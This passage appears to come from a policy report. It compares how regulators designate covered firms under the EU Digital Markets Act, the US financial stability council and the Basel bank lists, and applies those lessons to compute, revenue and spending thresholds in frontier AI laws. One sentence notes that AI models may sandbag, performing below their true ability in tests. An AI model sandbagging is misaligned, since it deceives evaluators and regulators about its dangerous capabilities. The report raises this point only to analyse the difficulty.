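ByteDance also argued that a company should only have to raise doubts about the presumption. The General Court disagreed, because the DMA requires arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A company must therefore show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is doubtful, though it doesn't have to disprove it conclusively. It can use non-numerical evidence, as long as it relates directly to the thresholds.

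ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyer said that 70–80% of TikTok users also use several other platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok.

On 15 October Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing the appeal. In Biondi's view, the Commission can reject a company's arguments without opening an investigation unless they are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses" (Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). The Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

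Schrepel objects that the "high degree of plausibility" standard has almost no basis in earlier case law. Of the 1,061 EU judgments in Schrepel's database, only the ByteDance ruling itself uses the phrase. In competition law, the authority has to prove its case. But the burden is deliberately reversed here, since a presumption only saves a regulator time if weak rebuttals fail quickly.

The AI Act and the Commission's guidelines for AI developers use much the same wording, so the courts will probably apply a similar standard to AI models.

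According to Biondi's opinion, a company has to submit all its evidence with the notification. This would cause serious trouble if the courts applied this rule to AI. Developers often have to notify before training starts, when they have only forecasts, so they could never use their final test scores. The Commission's guidelines accept later evidence, but they aren't binding. A drafter who copies the DMA's wording should therefore put the right to submit later results in the law itself.

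The DMA also offers a compromise on duties during a pending rebuttal, suspending them only if the rebuttal passes a quick initial check. The Commission did not designate iMessage or the three Microsoft services while it investigated their rebuttals, so none of the duties applied to them. TikTok's rebuttal was weaker and did not suspend its duties. If frontier AI rules worked the same way, a developer could not delay its duties by filing a hopeless rebuttal.

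Suspending duties for models that pass the check still carries a risk for AI. If 3 harmless models and 1 dangerous one pass, each month of suspension spares 3 developers unnecessary work but leaves 1 dangerous model outside the rules. That is worthwhile only if exempting a dangerous model does less than three times as much harm as covering a harmless one. For rules meant to prevent mass casualties, the AI Act's approach of keeping the duties in force is safer.

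### Designating services below the thresholds

The Commission first used Article 3(8) for iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets. It opened the investigation on 5 September 2023 and designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024. The system had 11 times as many business users as the threshold requires but slightly too few end-users, so a fixed threshold alone would have excluded it. The Commission expected the number of end-users to rise and found that both groups would have difficulty leaving.

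Cloud computing was a bigger omission. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has about 28% of the world market and Microsoft's Azure about 21%, yet neither met the thresholds. Kirkwood cites a Bloomberg report that cloud providers sell mostly through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The DMA lists cloud computing among its services, but its drafters chose a measure of size that works best for consumer platforms. Training compute similarly understates a model's capability when the developer relies on distillation or on more computation per answer.

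The European Commission opened investigations into Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure on 18 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). It told the companies its preliminary view on 25 June 2026 and designated both services on 8 December. According to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the main reasons were that AWS and Azure are the two largest providers in the EU, that they have led the market for nearly two decades, and that their proprietary technology makes it difficult for businesses to switch.

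Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, so the duties will take effect in June 2027, almost 19 months after the investigations began. The full delay is longer because the DMA had already applied for two and a half years when the Commission opened the investigations. *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court, while Microsoft complains that regulators ignored the growth of Google's cloud business.

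Designation may also achieve little for cloud customers. Kirkwood notes that the DMA's drafters wrote few of its duties with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating how well the law suits them. An AI law could have the same problem if the deciding body applied duties designed for chatbots to a specialised biology model.

All eight investigations described here ended the way their opening suggested. The five into strong rebuttals, including X's, ended without designation, and the three into services below the thresholds ended with it. The Commission presumably investigates only when it already has a good case, and it needs the evidence to defend its decision in court. Still, the pattern supports letting a regulator designate provisionally while it investigates, because the Commission's investigations have confirmed its initial view of a below-threshold service every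 time.

### How the courts reviewed the decisions

EU judges have mostly upheld the Commission's decisions. In July 2026 the General Court dismissed Apple's argument that its five app stores were separate services and that only the iPhone's store met the thresholds. The General Court's *Digital services* (2026) explains that the stores all have the same purpose, connecting app developers with users, whatever the device. A court that applied this reasoning to AI would be unlikely to let a developer escape a compute threshold by giving one model several names.

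The Commission's only defeat was over Facebook Marketplace, Meta's classified ads service. Meta had changed Marketplace at the end of July 2023, about five weeks before the designation, but the Commission considered only data from the previous three years. PwC's *Digital Markets Act* calls this an error of law and adds that the Commission had not explained its classification well enough for Meta to understand it or a court to review it. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta's designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA* reports that the judges upheld the designation of Messenger, which has its own app and far exceeds the thresholds.

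Meta's victory had little practical effect. The ruling came on 3 June 2026, almost three years after the designation, and Marketplace had already left the list in April 2025 because it no longer had enough business users. Agence Europe reported that the Commission called the impact "limited" (*European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation as gatekeeper*, 2026).

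Going to court didn't delay the duties either. ByteDance asked the General Court to suspend its designation while the case was pending, but the court refused in February 2024, a month before the duties took effect. ByteDance got a ruling in eight months through an expedited procedure, while Opera waited more than two years.

In Opera's case, the General Court held that a company can challenge a decision to exempt a rival from designation, which gives competitors as well as the regulator a reason to check exemptions. Under the AI Act, a rival developer might have the same right but no way to use it, because the Commission doesn't have to publish the rebuttals it accepts.

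### The US council that stopped designating

The Financial Stability Oversight Council consists mainly of the heads of US financial regulators. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after large non-bank companies, such as the insurer AIG, helped cause the financial crisis. The Council can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure or activities could threaten US financial stability.

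A designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the serving voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the Council and can therefore block any designation alone. When all ten voting seats are filled, two-thirds means seven votes.

Under its guidance of 2012, the Council began with a numeric filter. A company went on to closer review if it had at least $50 billion in assets and also met one of five other tests:

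- $20 billion in debt
- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities
- $30 billion in credit default swaps (a form of insurance against the company's default)
- assets of at least 15 times its equity
- short-term debt of at least 10% of its assets

The Council used these figures only to decide which firms to examine, which is the role Heim and Koessler propose for compute. Crossing them created no duty or presumption, so the Council still had to make the whole case for designation.

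The Council designated four companies. The first two were AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It designated the insurer Prudential that September by seven votes to two, when seven was the minimum required. It designated MetLife, another insurer, in December 2014, 17 months after telling the company that it had reached the final stage of review.

MetLife sued, and a federal district court in Washington overturned the designation in March 2016. The Council had promised in its guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and asked what would follow. The judge held that the Council had abandoned its guidance without admitting or explaining the change. The judge also found it unreasonable that the Council had refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

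As with Marketplace, the public body lost because of how it had reached and explained its decision. The judge did not find that MetLife was safe. An AI regulator should therefore publish only criteria that it can apply in every case, and show in each decision that it has applied them. For example, if it promises in its guidance to estimate the probability that someone will misuse a model, a court may overturn any designation that lacks such an estimate.

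The Council voted to release the other three companies. GE Capital sold most of its business, cutting its assets by more than half, and the Council released it in June 2016. This was probably the power's clearest success, because designation gave the company a reason to become less dangerous. AIG had also shrunk by the time the Council released it in September 2017, under the first Trump administration. Prudential, however, had more assets when the Council released it in October 2018 than when it was designated, and the Council relied largely on a new analysis of the risks. Because the government had dropped its appeal in the MetLife case in January 2018, Prudential's release left no non-bank company designated.

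In 2019 the Council rewrote its guidance to drop the numeric filter, give priority to regulating risky activities across the industry, and require a cost-benefit analysis and an estimate of the likelihood of distress before any designation. Janet Yellen, Treasury Secretary under President Biden, later said that a single designation could take six years under these rules. The Council removed the two requirements in November 2023. Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary in the second Trump administration, called for more attention to economic growth and the burden of regulation in the Council's December 2025 annual report. The Council appears to have designated no non-bank company since MetLife.

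Political change therefore ended the use of this power without any change in the law. Even a sympathetic administration didn't revive it, perhaps because each case would have taken years and ended in court.

For banks, the same act of 2010 automatically applied stricter standards to every bank group with at least $50 billion in assets, without requiring officials to vote on each one. Opponents had to persuade Congress to change the threshold. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which was below the new threshold with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that looser rules had weakened supervision.

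A numeric presumption protects a law against a regulator that doesn't want to act, but not against a legislature that changes the number. A law that relies mainly on designation is protected against neither. This is a strong reason to keep a compute figure in AI laws even as it becomes less accurate.

### Why AI models are a harder case

The biggest difference is speed. The table shows how long the main decisions took and how much the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall in that time, assuming a sixfold drop each year.

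| Case | Period | Time | Compute needed falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, rebuttal rejected | Notification to designation | 64 days | 1.4 |
| iMessage, Bing and Edge, rebuttals accepted | Investigation | 160 days | 2.2 |
| iPadOS, below the thresholds | Investigation | 237 days | 3.2 |
| AWS and Azure, below the thresholds | Investigation | 385 days | 6.6 |
| MetLife | Notice of final review to designation | 17 months | 13 |

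The presumption would work quickly enough for AI, but designation after an investigation would not. At the pace of Anthropic's public models since June 2026, the leading score on Anthropic's capability index would rise by about 20 points, three times the gap between o1 and o3, during an investigation as long as the one into AWS. By the time of the decision, the model under investigation would be far behind the frontier, and its developer would probably have replaced it.

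Gatekeepers and insurers also change slowly. AWS was largely the same business after 385 days, and most of the evidence from the start of the investigation was still valid at the end. Even so, the Commission lost the Marketplace case because it ignored a change made five weeks earlier. An AI developer can change a model's abilities several times in a few months, so a regulator would have to keep repeating its tests or set a date in law for judging the model.

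The evidence is weaker for AI than for digital markets or finance. Turnover and assets appear in audited accounts. Companies argue about how to count users, but an annex to the DMA sets out the method. No equivalent method exists for dangerous capabilities, and models may sandbag by performing below their true ability in tests. The 30% success rate for DMA rebuttals is therefore a poor forecast for AI. Some developers of harmless models will fail because they can't prove that a dangerous capability is absent, while others may succeed because their tests missed one.

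Late designation also does less harm in the older regimes. If the Commission designates a cloud service a year late, customers pay too much for another year, but the new duties can still help them afterwards. A financial company can do sudden and enormous damage, but if it hasn't yet failed, a late designation still puts it under the Federal Reserve's supervision. With frontier AI, a late designation may come after a developer has published a dangerous model's parameters, when nobody can recall the copies.

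Both older regimes designate companies rather than individual products, although the DMA also lists the services to which the duties apply. Designating AI developers in the same way would be faster than designating each model, because one decision would cover all of a developer's models. If a developer released a new leading model every four months, three successors would appear during a 385-day investigation into one model, and each might need its own investigation.

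The law could spare the developer's small models by applying the duties only to models above a low compute threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP. The deciding body would then need to establish only once that the developer can build frontier models, and the developer could still seek an exemption for any model that is clearly weaker.

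## Adding a revenue or spending condition

Several laws and bills that cover whole developers impose the heaviest duties on a company only if its training compute exceeds the threshold and its revenue or spending is also large. This is the conjunctive test, C AND S in the earlier notation.

### Two tiers in California and New York

California's SB 53 defines two classes of developer, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly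 analysis.

The duties that apply to every frontier developer are light, and none of them requires testing for dangerous abilities. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report with contact details, the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

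Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Their release reports must summarise those assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. They also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now works in much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's compute threshold, revenue threshold and two classes of developer, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days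 in California, and large developers must register with the state and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The civil penalties for missing reports and false statements apply only to large frontier developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller developer that reported nothing.

The original RAISE Act of December 2025 used costs instead of revenue. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, so the cost condition would have raised the effective threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Cheaper chips would have raised that threshold every year, although efficiency gains are a reason to lower it.

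The original act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost exceeded $5 million (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). The amended act has no such clause, so New York lost a way to regulate small models that imitate large ones.

### South Korea's non-financial conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Eichen writes in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the safety duties for frontier models apply only if a model's cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP, the model represents the state of the art, and it can have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

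The added conditions concern the model, so this test doesn't exempt a dangerous model merely because its developer is poor. But it loses the main advantage of a revenue test, which is that an accountant can apply it. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group, complained to the Korean government in August that other terms in the draft rules were vague. In the same filing, BSA (2026) treats any model above 10^26 FLOP as covered, as if the other two conditions made no difference. A government working group is reviewing the law, and BSA expects the group to consider whether a compute threshold is still appropriate.

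Korea does use revenue for a smaller purpose, which is to decide which foreign AI companies must appoint a local representative. A company with no address in the country must appoint one if it has total annual revenue above 1 trillion won, AI service revenue above 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in Korea. Size is a sensible test for this duty, because the duty exists to give the government someone to contact and has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

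### Anthropic's framework and the federal bills

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposed a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's. It would cover developers above that threshold that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. All covered developers would fall into a single class, and their duties would go well beyond California's, including independent evaluation, security programmes and a risk report every six months. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models come to need less compute. Kaplan's disclosure in December suggests that this is already happening.

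Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have led the main effort in Congress, beginning with a discussion draft dated 2 June, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year to publish safety frameworks, according to a CQ-Roll Call report on ArcaMax. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft, unlike the state laws, set a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, and that it would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. A small company could therefore have been exempt from both federal and state rules. The draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing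 the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The two representatives then turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it was still in committee in September. Its compute figure is 10^26. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, a company counts as a large developer if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The bill also has a separate class for "very large" developers.

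The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold is $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year, a third of Anthropic's figure. But the bill requires a company to meet both its revenue and spending thresholds, whereas Anthropic's financial test requires only one. A company that spent $5 billion before its first sale would meet Anthropic's test but would not be a large developer under the bill.

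A new Under Secretary of Commerce could also "increase" the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the change most likely to be needed is a lower compute threshold, which would require a new act of Congress.

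A third text, a 37-page draft bill last edited on 29 September, became public in October. It sets the compute figure at 10^25 and uses a $500 million revenue test to separate two tiers (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Rijo treated the draft's origin as unverified because it doesn't name Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company has since told lawmakers it will rewrite part of the draft, which leaves little doubt that the draft came from Anthropic.

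| Rule | Status | Compute figure | Further condition for the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 | Group gross revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Same as California |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | At least 10^26 | State-of-the-art model with a risk of widespread and significant impact |
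| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, group revenue over $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal of June 2026 | Over 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million a year, or AI research spending over $1 billion a year |
| Leaked draft | Unfinished draft, September 2026 | Over 10^25 | Revenue over $500 million |

### Would 10^25 FLOP cover Silicon Valley?

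Training runs of any given size get cheaper every year, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. David Sacks objected that a threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, but higher thresholds have the same problem. JD Supra, a legal commentary site, cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030.

The conclusion doesn't follow for Anthropic's June framework. A startup could train a model with 10^25 FLOP for a few million dollars and still have no duties, because cheaper compute lowers its spending and doesn't raise its revenue. If it had $50 million in AI revenue and tripled that every year, it would pass $500 million after a little over two years, and by then it would no longer be the kind of company Sacks was worried about.

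Sacks has a better case against the leaked draft. Its lower tier includes anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 FLOP, whatever their revenue, so it could cover many startups. The burden on them would depend on the lower tier's obligations. If the final bill required no more of them than California's short release report, the burden would be small even for a company with twenty employees.

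Safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak, but the main complaints Stanciuc describes are about evaluators and the power to block models rather than its scope. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would find it much harder to stop a dangerous model. The leaked draft's scope is broader than the Act's in one respect, because its compute figure is ten times lower.

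The dispute over preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law, affects scope. The draft would stop states from imposing their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation. If this restriction applied even to developers that the federal law leaves out, no state could cover them with a lower threshold or its own designation power. Anthropic has conceded that its preemption wording was "not precise enough". A drafter could solve the problem by preempting state rules only for developers that the federal law covers.

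### The case for sparing small developers

A financial condition mainly protects companies that can't afford the duties. Suppose that evaluation, security and reporting cost $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 10% for one that earns $50 million, and the smaller company may not have anyone who knows how to run the tests. If such companies give up on large models, only a few rich companies will be left in the market. A financial condition also lets the regulator spend its time on developers that have the staff to answer its questions.

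A gross revenue test doesn't necessarily exclude universities. Many large research universities take in well over $500 million a year from fees, grants and hospitals, so one that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP could count as a large frontier developer in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York, unlike California, explicitly exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state. Anthropic's test would exclude most universities without an exemption, because it counts only revenue from AI.

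Counting only AI revenue creates another problem, because it can be unclear how much revenue comes from AI. If a search company uses AI to choose which advertisements to show, one could attribute all, some or none of its advertising income to AI. Gross revenue is much harder to dispute. The attribution problem matters less for the largest companies under Anthropic's spending alternative, since they spend far more than $1 billion on AI research.

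### The case against

A model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that new legislation might then be necessary.

A revenue condition also tends to miss some of the cases where a late response does the most harm. A developer that publishes its model's parameters, as DeepSeek did with V3, earns little from them directly, because anyone can run a copy without paying the developer. A company that keeps its best model for internal research has no sales revenue from it. Revenue is a good guide to danger only when developers sell access to their strongest models, and they may be less willing to do so as models become more dangerous.

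In the earlier example of 40 models, the revenue condition dropped one dangerous model and two harmless ones, which was worthwhile only if a miss did less than twice as much harm as a false alarm. Two tiers raise this limit a little, because the dropped developers keep some duties. Suppose the light duties prevent 30% of the harm that the full duties would prevent, at 10% of the burden. Dropping the dangerous model then does 70% as much harm as a full miss, and dropping the two harmless ones avoids 90% of the burden of two false alarms. The condition is therefore worthwhile if a miss does less than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm (1.8 ÷ 0.7).

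That is still far too low for mass-casualty risks. A drafter who wants a second tier should put more safety duties in it, and a short test for dangerous abilities would do more good than a list of supported languages. If the light duties prevented 80% of the harm at 40% of the burden, the limit on k would rise to 6. Structure (a)'s designation power would also help, because the regulator could place a small developer under the full duties if its model showed dangerous abilities on the test. None of the US texts in the table appears to include such a power.

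### Regulating companies instead of single models

Another reason some people support a financial condition is that they think the company is the right thing to regulate. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, and proposed triggers based on features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research, instead of the properties of each model.

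Many safety duties require company-wide systems, such as protecting unreleased parameters from theft, giving employees a safe way to report problems and controlling the internal use of AI. A company can also combine models in ways that a compute count for each model misses. If it distils a large model into a small one, a rule for single models may cover only the large one, while a rule for the company can cover both.

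SB 53 uses revenue to decide which companies must write a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only a company's frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer with one old model above that threshold and five stronger ones below it could write a framework for the old model alone.

Anthropic's framework goes further, because its six-monthly risk reports would cover every model a developer offers to others and any substantially riskier models it uses internally. But the company's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply the rules "only to models trained using more than 10²⁵" operations. The broader version is better, as long as very small models are exempt.

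Regulating companies has weaknesses too. A new company may build its first dangerous model before it has much revenue, and an existing company can move a risky project into a separate firm. The law also has to specify when coverage ends. In California, anyone who "has trained" a frontier model is a frontier developer, apparently permanently, even if they have stopped building AI. The revenue condition, by contrast, is reassessed every year.

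### Four developers

Suppose four developers have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds every compute figure in the table. The first is a large laboratory with $20 billion in AI revenue. The second is a startup with $50 million in AI revenue. The third is a subsidiary of an online retailer, with $5 million in AI revenue of its own. The retailer has $80 billion in gross revenue, none of it from AI, and spends $800 million a year on AI research elsewhere in the group. The fourth is a state laboratory that sells nothing. We assume that these figures have been the same for three years and that government funding doesn't count as revenue.

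| Developer | AI research spending a year | Anthropic's test | SB 53's heavier duties | FRONTIER Act's "large" class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | $15 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Startup | $400 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Retailer's subsidiary | $400 million | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| State laboratory | $1.5 billion | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

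The tests give the same result only for the large laboratory. Anthropic's test excludes the startup, presumably by design, because the company is far below both financial thresholds. The startup still faces an annual independent audit under the FRONTIER Act, because it has $150 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending over 36 months. If investors gave the startup $3 billion and it raised its research spending to $1.2 billion a year, Anthropic's test would cover it too, even if its sales didn't change.

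The subsidiary's own revenue and spending are too low to meet Anthropic's test, and the scope provisions have no clause on affiliates, so on a literal reading its parent's revenue and spending don't count. This is probably an oversight in a short policy document, not a deliberate exemption, but a law copied from it would have the same gap.

The state laboratory meets Anthropic's test through its spending, provided the law applies to governments. New York's RAISE Act does not, because it defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. A foreign government's laboratory is therefore outside both of the Act's classes.

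### Counting the group, and counting spending

Group aggregation adds up the revenue or spending of companies under the same control. This prevents a large company from staying below the threshold by keeping its models in a subsidiary that licenses them to the rest of the group for a token fee. In California and New York, an affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. The retailer's $80 billion therefore counts toward its subsidiary's total.

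The same rule can unexpectedly cover small companies. If one fund controls two AI developers with $300 million in revenue each, their total is $600 million and both count as large. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates may include major investors. A minority stake shouldn't count unless it brings control, but SB 53 doesn't define control, and investors often have vetoes and board seats. A drafter could avoid many disputes by presuming control above a set share of votes.

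With a group clause, Anthropic's test would cover the retailer's subsidiary, because the group spends $1.2 billion on AI research. If the rest of the group spent only $300 million, the total would be $700 million and the test would still not cover the subsidiary, even though its parent is very wealthy. If the condition is meant to exempt developers that can't afford to comply, the group's gross revenue is the better measure.

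Spending usually comes before revenue, so the spending alternative applies to a developer while it is still building its models. California's revenue test takes effect later because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. If it released a new model every four months, it could release three in 2027 without publishing a safety framework for any of them.

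The spending test becomes less effective as efficiency improves. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year and compute prices stay constant, a research programme that costs $1 billion today could cost much less next year, though salaries won't fall at the same rate. Anthropic's yearly review could correct this, provided the agency has the power to lower the thresholds.

### Why a treaty cannot rely on revenue

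Most developers covered by a national law are companies with audited accounts. A treaty would also have to cover government laboratories, which may have no revenue and may have secret budgets. If the treaty used only a revenue condition, a state could exempt its most dangerous project by moving it from a company to a ministry. Governments that suspected each other of doing this would have little reason to restrict their own companies.

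Aggregating revenue across a corporate group works poorly for government-owned laboratories. If the government counts as the owner, every state-owned company in the country is an affiliate, and even a small state-owned software firm would meet any revenue threshold. Otherwise, the laboratory is assessed alone, with zero revenue.

The spending alternative is better, but a state can make its spending look small. If a laboratory uses 100,000 chips that another ministry bought, and its own $600 million budget covers only salaries and electricity, it would fall below Anthropic's $1 billion line. At an assumed market rent of $2 per chip-hour, a year's use of those chips would cost 100,000 × 8,760 × $2, or about $1.75 billion. A treaty should therefore value resources at market prices, whoever paid for them. Even then, exchange rates would move countries above and below the line, and accounting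 rules would determine whether $3 billion of chips counts as $3 billion this year or $600 million a year for five years.

Counting the total compute a developer uses for AI development in a year would be simpler than measuring revenue or spending. At the same rent, $1 billion pays for about 57,000 chips running all year. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed, together they perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. A treaty could use that number as its second condition for both companies and ministries, and inspectors could check a developer's declaration against the number of chips in its data centres. States that wanted to exempt their small companies would still have to ensure that a low-spending developer with a dangerous model could be designated.

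## How existing international bodies decide what goes on a list

For a treaty to cover a dangerous model whose developer spends little, its member states need a way to decide whether a model is dangerous. No international body makes such decisions about AI yet, but others have long decided which banks, drugs and chemicals should be subject to extra obligations. The four regimes below all combine technical criteria with a collective decision, but they handle disagreement between states very differently.

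### Large banks: a formula agreed in advance

A global systemically important bank (G-SIB) is one whose failure could damage the world's financial system. Banks on the G-SIB list must hold extra capital to absorb losses and plan for their own orderly failure. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, designs and runs the method for scoring banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which also includes finance ministries, publishes the list every November.

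The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the method, which uses thirteen indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, links with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, and complexity. A bank's score on an indicator is its share of the total for all the banks in the sample, multiplied by 10,000. For example, a bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, and any bank that scores above 130 is a G-SIB.

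Suppose a bank's five category scores are 150, 200, 100, 120 and 60. Its average is 126, so it stays off the list. If it takes on more derivatives and its complexity score, the last of the five, rises from 60 to 90, the average becomes 132 and the bank joins the list. Every further 100 points above the cut-off moves a bank into a higher "bucket" with a larger capital requirement. The Basel Committee's original proposal, *Global systemically important banks* (2011), set these requirements at 1% to 3.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets.

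Because the score is a share, it doesn't rise when all banks grow at the same rate. A single bank also has little influence on the others' scores. If a bank with 3% of the sample's exposures doubles in size, the total grows by 3% and every other bank's size score falls by about 3%. If a compute threshold is set at a fraction of the largest training run, however, a single developer can raise it for everyone by carrying out a larger run.

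Far more banks have to report data than end up on the list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). The reporting banks are the 75 largest in the world, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add. Supervisors can therefore see a bank approaching the cut-off, whereas an AI regulator may know nothing about a model just below the compute threshold.

Supervisors can also add a bank that scores below 130. The committee expects this to be rare and requires verifiable evidence about how much damage the bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. The 2011 proposal covered 28 banks, including one that qualified only because its home supervisor thought it should.

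The standard of proof for such adjustments depends on which authority proposes them. The Basel Committee demands a stronger justification from a bank's home supervisor for lowering the bank's capital requirement than for raising it. Authorities in other countries need better evidence to raise the requirement than to lower it. This guards against governments that protect their own banks or try to burden foreign ones.

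Influential states can still get the method changed in their favour. The Basel Committee (2022) agreed to calculate a second score for G-SIBs based in the European banking union. This score gives them 66% of the reduction they would get if business within the union counted as domestic. Suppose a bank scores 340 and the full reduction would be 30 points. Its second score is 340 − 0.66 × 30, or about 320, which puts it in a lower bucket. The change took no bank off the list. The Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for large US banks, complained in *The Unlevel Playing Field Gets Even Steeper* that nobody had published a detailed proposal for comment.

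After the committee runs the formula and considers any adjustments, it sends its recommendations to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which makes the final decision with national authorities. The FSB decides by consensus under its charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012), so in theory one member could block the whole list. There appears to be no public record of this happening. A government that wanted to keep its bank off the list would have to dispute published figures or reopen a method it had already accepted.

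The latest list, published on 25 November 2026, includes 29 banks, five of them Chinese and state-owned. Only two banks changed buckets, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). France's BNP Paribas moved up and Japan's MUFG moved down. BNP Paribas's extra capital requirement will be 2% and MUFG's will be 1%, according to Walker's *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (2026).

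The process is slow. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) used data from the end of 2024 to set requirements that rise in January 2027. On the same schedule, BNP Paribas will need its extra capital from January 2028, two years after the date of the data, and its old requirement applies until then. Reductions take effect immediately unless the national authority delays them. Slow increases suit banks, which need time to raise capital, but rules on dangerous AI would need quick increases and cautious reductions.

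States don't need a formal opt-out because the list isn't binding. The Basel Committee (2025) describes its decisions as having no legal force, and national regulators have to turn them into law. But the committee reviews each member's rules and grades them from "compliant" to "non-compliant". This softer pressure has kept the list in use every year since 2011, while the legally binding US power to designate non-bank financial firms fell out of use.

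### Drugs: expert advice and a vote

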